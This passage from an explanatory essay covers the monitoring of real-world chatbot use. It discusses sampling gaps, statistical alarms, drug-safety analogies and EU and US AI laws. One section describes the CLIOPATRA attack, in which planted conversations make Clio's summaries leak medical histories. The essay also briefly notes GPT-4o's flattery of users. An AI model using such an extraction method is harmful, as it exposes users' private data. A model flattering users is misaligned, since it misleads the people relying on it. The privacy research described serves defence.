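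The survey's sample is biased too: about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also uses Claude to interview users, and 81,000 took part in December 2025. The interviewing tool isn't available in Anthropic's commercial products, so these interviews can't fill the gaps in what the company knows about business use.

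Donated chat histories let outsiders go back to the conversations to answer new questions, which they can't do with a developer's published totals. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, a script on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. But such a collection covers only people willing to share their histories, and it misses anyone who uses AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine.

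Incident reports can reveal harm to people who never used the product, such as a child whose picture a classmate has altered. They can also reveal problems with products whose traffic the developer never sees. But somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with AI and report it. Because harmless use produces no reports, a count of incidents can't show what share of use causes harm.

### What the records leave out

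Some kinds of use are missing from most of these sources, and work published in 2026 has filled the gaps unevenly.

- **Business traffic.** The Clio results of 2024 covered only individuals, and the main ChatGPT series still does. OpenAI now publishes separate figures for organisations. Anthropic samples traffic from firms that connect their own software to Claude, and Appel and colleagues found that office and administrative tasks had risen to 13% of it by November 2025. The outside researchers who used Clio in 2026 got no business data.
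- **Customers whose data the developer doesn't keep.** Some organisations have agreements under which Anthropic retains nothing, and it leaves them out of Clio. None of the 2026 studies seems to have closed this gap. A developer could perhaps offer such customers a classifier to run themselves, and ask only for the totals.
- **Chats that users keep out of the record.** OpenAI's series excludes deleted conversations and people who have opted out of training. Its deployment simulation also left out temporary chats. Donated histories probably lack deleted and temporary chats too, so surveys may be the only way to learn about them, if people answer honestly.
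- **Banned accounts.** OpenAI removes these from its series as well, so the published figures leave out much of the misuse that it caught.
- **Downloaded models.** Nobody sends the developer a record of what happens on a home computer. OpenRouter's study of open-weight models helps a little, but it covers only people who use them through an online service.
- **Products built by other firms.** A developer may see a request to summarise a document without knowing whether it came from a law firm's software or a student's app. Anthropic's figures also cover only traffic that reaches it directly, which leaves out customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service. The firm that runs the product can see more, and *AI in the Enterprise*, the study of Microsoft's Copilot, shows that such figures can be published.

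A sample can also misrepresent usage because of when it was taken. Anthropic's February 2026 sample covered one week, when coursework made up 12% of Claude.ai conversations, down from 19% in November, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Anthropic has since begun sampling every day. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

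### When an agent does the talking

Counting conversations becomes harder when a person gives an agent one instruction and the agent works alone for hours. Claude Code splits a programming job into many smaller requests to the model, and Anthropic's classifiers label each one as a separate task. If someone asks an agent to plan a wedding, it might make 200 requests to the model as it compares prices, reads web pages and fills in a spreadsheet. A count of requests would show 200 small office tasks, but not that they were all part of planning a wedding.

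In 2026 Anthropic began classifying what each session produces as well as what the user asked for. It found a definite product in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, most often an explanation (17%) or a document or report (15%). This classification would record the wedding plan as a plan, but a developer would still need the original instruction to know what it was for. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, is studying about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, mainly to estimate how much time the tool saves.

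Exchanges between AI agents are harder to study because there may be no human message to classify. Anthropic expects more of these exchanges and thinks that people and simple classifiers may be unable to interpret some of them. It hasn't yet published a method for studying them.

### The privacy objection

Some people will object to any machine studying their conversations, even if no human reads them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find Clio invasive, but argue that a developer can't find unexpected harms without looking, and that publishing the method lets others judge it.

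A more technical objection is that the summaries might leak private information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) built a local copy of Clio and tried to recover details from invented medical conversations. They planted other conversations, written so that Clio would group them with the target conversation and reveal the target's contents in the summary. Knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the histories they extracted were almost never wrong. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

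Anthropic accepts that such attacks are a risk but considers them impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know when a study was taking place and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the groups it had shared with outside researchers, and they couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues answer that this audit didn't consider an attack by the researchers themselves or their acquaintances, who would know a study's design. They think Clio's privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations.

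Such an attack would be hard to carry out. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 2,000 and drops groups smaller than 50. An attacker would have to plant roughly 100,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the victim's conversation would still have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being sampled. Someone who had discussed the same illness in 100 conversations would be more exposed, with about a 5% chance that at least one was sampled. The attack therefore seems a poor way to learn a particular person's secrets today, but a larger sample or an insider who knew the timing would make it easier.

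OpenAI's published figures have a mathematical protection that Clio lacks, called differential privacy. OpenAI adds random noise to its totals so that no one can reliably tell from them whether a particular message was in the data. According to the notes to the first version of the data, this guarantee applies to each message, so someone who sends 300 messages about the same illness has weaker protection than someone who sends one.

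Tamkin and colleagues didn't add noise to their data because noise, though easy to add to a number, is hard to add to a written description. The safest data to publish are therefore totals for fixed categories, but these are also the most likely to hide a new use. Noise of around 50 messages hardly affects a total of 28,000, but it would obscure a new use with only 40 messages.

Anthropic drops some of Clio's protections for its own safety work. It keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to individual accounts, so it can act against people who break its rules. Only a few authorised staff can see these results, and Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a Clio group. Users have to trust that Anthropic keeps to those limits, since the Imperial College audit covered only the data Anthropic shared with researchers.

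Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially for future outside studies. That will make individuals harder to identify, but it will also delay the discovery of new uses. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, researchers can see a use once it reaches 0.02% of traffic if the minimum is 50, but only once it reaches 0.2% if the minimum is 500.

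## What should monitoring watch for, and what should follow from it?

A developer that can sort its traffic by use still has to decide which changes deserve attention. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six categories. Each category has a question, such as whether the system still works as intended or is secure against misuse. None of the six questions is about what people use the system for. Vadlamani and colleagues borrow these categories and count finding unanticipated uses as part of checking that a system works as intended. But an unplanned use can grow for years while the system works perfectly, as happened when people used the telephone to gossip.

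### Where to look

A developer should measure the whole usage distribution, including uses that break no rule. OpenAI built its defences for GPT-3 around influence operations and then caught people doing many other things. The team behind Gretel, the Strasbourg messaging service, noticed people chatting in its help channel because it was monitoring general use of the service. Anthropic would not have learned that programmers were using Claude Code for office work if it had monitored only for banned uses.

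The firm should look most closely at uses it considers trivial or improper, because its staff are the least likely to bring them up. Saloon music on the phonograph and gossip on the telephone were uses of this kind. One easy check is to have staff rank the known uses by importance and compare their ranking with each use's measured share of traffic. Most of the uses they rank low will turn out to be minor, but any that account for a large share of traffic are worth a week of someone's time to investigate.

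Resellers and local operators often see a new use first. Louis Glass, who ran a local phonograph company, was earning money from coin-operated machines while others in the trade still thought the phonograph belonged in the office. But local operators don't always welcome a new use. The telephone manager in Seattle wanted less gossip on the line, and the executive who later defended it worked at AT&T's headquarters. Local operators are therefore more reliable on what customers do than on whether to encourage it.

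For AI, the local operators are the firms that build products on a model. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google, assigns the developer of a health product to track the system's stability, and the organisation that adopts it to track safety and, for consumer products, how people use it. The paper warns that each organisation may keep its data to itself, so a developer probably needs to ask for usage summaries in its contracts.

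Monitoring also needs several measures. On Minitel, the number of calls did not show how much time people spent on messages. For each use, a developer should record at least the number of messages, the time spent, the number of people, and the share of messages from the heaviest 1% of users. That share shows whether a use is widespread or concentrated in a small group.

Finally, the developer should measure again after every new feature or price change rather than wait for the next scheduled study. Paid conversation on Minitel took off after the telephone administration changed the billing, texting spread with prepaid plans, and people flooded X with sexualised pictures within days of the launch of an image-editing feature. Price changes are easier to overlook as a reason to retest because the model stays the same. If a chatbot switches from charging per message to a flat fee, the same users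 may have much longer conversations.

### An alarm with numbers

Suppose a developer labels a random sample of 100,000 conversations every week. Over the past year, 0.10% of them, or about 100 a week, have been about changing the dose of a prescribed medicine. This week there are 140.

Random sampling alone would make the count vary from week to week. If *n* is the sample size and *p* is the usual share, the typical variation (the standard deviation) is

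√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(100,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 10

A count of 140 is four standard deviations above normal, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 weeks. The developer needs a threshold this strict because it watches many uses at once. The following comparison of thresholds assumes that it tracks 1,000 uses, each making up about 0.10% of conversations.

| Alarm goes off at | Chance of a false alarm for one use in one week | False alarms a week across 1,000 uses |
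|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3% | about 30 |
| 130 | 0.2% | about 2 |
| 140 | 0.01% | about 0.1 (five a year) |

This calculation depends on a reliable baseline. If the developer had only last week's count of 100 for comparison, both counts would contain random error, and an increase of 40 would be about 2.6 standard deviations. Across 1,000 uses, chance alone would produce about five such increases every week. Comparing each week only with the one before also misses slow growth. A use that grows by 5% a week goes from 100 to 105 in the first week, which is too small a change to notice, but it reaches 140 in the seventh week and nearly doubles in 14.

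Even a real increase may have an ordinary explanation. Tax questions rise before a tax deadline, and a new version of the classifier may label the same conversations differently. The share of conversations about medicine can also rise from 0.10% to 0.14% with no increase in their number, if 29% of the other traffic has moved to another product. Somebody should first check the absolute numbers and relabel an old sample with the current classifier.

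ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so a rise of 0.04 percentage points would mean 7.2 million more messages a week. A use with a share of only 0.01% would account for 1.8 million messages. But it would appear only about ten times in the sample, and a 40% rise would bring that to 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developer would need a sample of a million to see that rise as clearly as the one in medicine. A privacy rule that hides groups smaller than 50 would remove all ten conversations.

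A second alarm should track how often the model fails within each use, because the overall failure rate can stay flat while the rate for one use rises. Vadlamani and colleagues suggest treating this as a statistical problem, in which the auditor sets a limit and keeps estimating the risk that the system is breaking it. They admit that for safety, unlike some kinds of fairness, people rarely agree on a limit precise enough to check.

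### What an alarm should trigger

The first alarm shows only that more people are asking about their medicine, so the developer should start with a new evaluation, such as having pharmacists grade the model's replies in 500 of these conversations. If they find five dangerous replies, the failure rate is about 1%. If medicine makes up 0.14% of messages, as it does of conversations, that rate would mean about 250,000 dangerous replies a week.

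| What the evaluation finds | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The model handles the use well | Add the use to the tests for the next release, and consider improving the product for it |
| The model makes mistakes that a quick change can fix | Change the product and test again |
| Other firms' products probably have the same problem | Notify those firms, and regulators if people may be getting hurt |
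| The mistakes are severe and nobody has a quick fix | Withdraw the feature or restore the previous model |

Product changes have to be quick. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that there is no time to retrain a whole model, which leaves measures such as a new system prompt, a filter or a warning. If someone asks about medicine, the model might ask which drug they take and tell them to call a pharmacist before changing the dose.

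Notices to outsiders matter because fixing the developer's own chat site doesn't fix an assistant that a pharmacy chain built on the same model. Rival developers' users are probably asking the same questions. A developer may hesitate to tell them because the notice reveals a fault and something about its customers, but the developer can describe the use and the failure without giving traffic figures.

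Before any alarm goes off, the developer should decide what will trigger each response. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had to choose between its ratings and its testers' doubts with a release pending. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees advance commitment as a critical feature of the European Union's code for AI developers. Because developers must define acceptable risk in advance, they can't adjust their tolerance when a model is ready for release. The same reasoning applies to alarms after release.

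Who receives the alarm also matters. The 1891 proposal to hand coin-operated phonographs to a separate department would have kept the business's best news from the people planning its future. The alarm should go to someone who can delay a release but isn't responsible for the product's sales, and the results should go to whoever writes the next model's tests. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues likewise insist that monitoring findings must feed into the next round of evaluation.

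### How medicine handles unplanned uses

Drug regulators have dealt with emergent uses for decades. A company tests a drug for a particular condition before approval, but doctors may then prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in the United States in 2001 was off-label, and found little or no scientific support for 73% of that use. Off-label prescribing is legal and often sensible, especially for children and people with rare diseases, whom companies seldom include in trials.

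After a drug is approved, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, and companies have to pass on the reports they receive. Analysts look for side effects that are unusually common among the reports for one drug. Suppose heart-valve damage appears in 2% of the reports about a diet pill and 0.1% of the reports about all other drugs. That ratio of 20 is high enough to justify an investigation, even though nobody knows how many people took the pill.

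This system is good at catching rare and distinctive harms. In the 1990s many American doctors prescribed two diet drugs together, fenfluramine and phentermine, although regulators had approved them only separately. In 1997 doctors reported an unusual heart valve disease in 24 women who had taken the combination. Fenfluramine, which had been on sale in the United States since 1973, left the market within months.

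Reports are much less useful for detecting harms that are already common. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug. An early trial raised suspicions. A later trial, which was testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, confirmed the risk, and the maker withdrew the drug in 2004. Most side effects also go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

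An American prescription usually doesn't state what the drug is for, and drug regulators partly fill that gap with insurance and hospital records. An AI developer can often tell what a user wants from the first line of a chatbot conversation, but rarely learns what happened next. For example, it can see that someone asked about stopping their tablets, but not that they were in hospital a fortnight later. No records comparable to the regulators' exist for chatbots.

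Emotional reliance on a chatbot is more like Vioxx than like the diet drugs, because loneliness and depression are common among people who have never used a chatbot. Incident reports are therefore unlikely to show whether chatbots worsen either. A randomised trial could, for example by giving some volunteers a version that encourages them to call a friend. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues similarly doubt that complaints and reports of serious incidents are enough for AI in health. They also want developers to test for "off-label reliance" before release.

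AI monitoring also has to work faster than drug monitoring. Fenfluramine was the same molecule in 1997 as in 1973, so reports from different years could be combined. A chatbot's maker may replace its model several times a year, and by the time enough reports accumulate about one version, most people will be using another.

### What the law requires

In Europe, the main detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, start on 2 August 2026. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models,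 and its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Three American states have passed very similar laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes SB 315 as largely modelled on the other two.

| | What developers must disclose about use | Incidents they must report | Usual deadline |
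|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | How people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it | Serious damage to infrastructure, security, health, rights, property or the environment, and any death | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Intended uses | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Intended uses | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |
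| Illinois SB 315 | Intended uses | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |

Three American state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", injuries resulting from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits largely unsupervised, or a model that escapes control. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same wording. All three laws shorten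 the reporting deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The European rules on use are broader. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must explain their assumptions about how people will use a model and state what would undermine their case that its risks are acceptable. They must also monitor it after release, and the suggested methods include collecting user feedback and searching public forums for patterns of use. A material change in use is one of the listed grounds for revising the report. The code also suggests quickly re-evaluating a model at certain points, such as when it gains an affordance or more people get access. Price changes aren't among the examples, though the history of Minitel suggests they should be.

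### Would these laws catch a lawful but risky use?

Suppose that over a year, 200 people stop taking a prescribed medicine on a chatbot's advice and become seriously ill. None of them broke a law by asking, and the developer never listed this as a use.

None of the three state laws would require an incident report, because the 200 illnesses are separate incidents and none involves a weapon, an unsupervised crime or a model out of control. The same would be true of 20,000 illnesses. Although the developer would have published its intended uses, it has no duty to publish the actual ones. The yearly independent audit that Illinois will require from 2028 probably wouldn't help either, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with rules that are mostly about catastrophic risk.

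The European code comes closer. It gives developers 15 days to report a case to the EU's AI Office once they have reason to suspect that their model seriously harmed someone's health. But this duty has the same weakness as the reporting of side effects, because somebody first has to suspect that the chatbot played a part.

It is less clear whether the code would make the developer act before anyone fell ill. The code is about "systemic" risks, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so bad advice about tablets may not count, since a much older chatbot could also give it. But the code also tells developers to consider risks to public health and names public mental health as an example. A change in use also requires a new report only if it undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, so a company that sees the new use as harmless doesn't have to revise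 anything.

These gaps are partly deliberate, since California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies and focused on the worst risks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that even within those limits, enforcement will rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York may be able to go further because its regulator has broad power to make rules, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

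Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and their effects rather than models. They argue that a general-purpose model's uses have so little in common that lawmakers fall back on technical properties such as computing power, which produces rules that are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The state laws fit this description because they apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would not cover a chatbot trained with less, even if half the country asked it about medicine. Regulating uses works well when they are known, as with hiring and lending, but lawmakers can't write rules for uses they haven't noticed.

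Existing laws already require developers to publish a model's intended uses at release. They could also require developers to publish, six months later, the measured share of actual use in each of the same categories, with a separate figure for uses that fit none of them. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish similar data voluntarily. These figures wouldn't prove that any use was harmful, but they would help doctors, teachers and journalists know where to look for harm.

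### When monitoring comes too late

The main objection to monitoring is that it finds harm only after somebody has suffered it. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, which was fast but still too late for anyone who had already stopped taking their medication. Even a perfect alarm would be nearly worthless if it came an hour after an attack with a biological weapon. The European code acknowledges this problem by listing speed and irreversibility among the features that can make a risk systemic.

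The objection holds for dangers that testers can name in advance, which call for capability evaluations and safeguards before release. Monitoring is meant to find dangers that testers can't foresee.

Developers can also reduce the damage done before an alarm by releasing a model or feature in stages. The code suggests expanding access as evidence from monitoring comes in. Suppose a new feature leads to a use that makes up 0.01% of messages, and one in 1,000 of those messages causes serious harm. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a full release would cause 1,800 harms a week, while a release to 1% of users would cause about 18 and still provide 18,000 messages of this kind to study. But 1% of users is still seven million people, and a single person could be enough for a catastrophic misuse. When that is the risk, it is better to vet the first users than to pick them at random.

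Near misses can give some warning too. If most people who try to misuse a model fail several times first, the developer can detect the attempts before anyone succeeds. The code counts near misses, along with actual incidents, as a reason to reassess a model. Monitoring for near misses does little against a careful attacker who succeeds at the first attempt or spreads the work across several companies' models.

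Downloadable models are the hardest case because the developer gets no record of use and can't change the system prompt or take the model back. Watching public forums and code-sharing sites reveals some uses, but the developer can apply what it learns only to its next model. The code suggests keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) private at first. A developer could offer the model through its own service for six months, study how people use it, and then decide whether to let them download it.

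That delay would hurt researchers and small firms, and a hosted trial would probably still underestimate sexual role play and deliberate misuse. The developer would have to assume that some people will remove the model's safeguards once they have a copy. It should therefore test the model without its safeguards before releasing the weights, and require a wider safety margin than for a model it can still withdraw.
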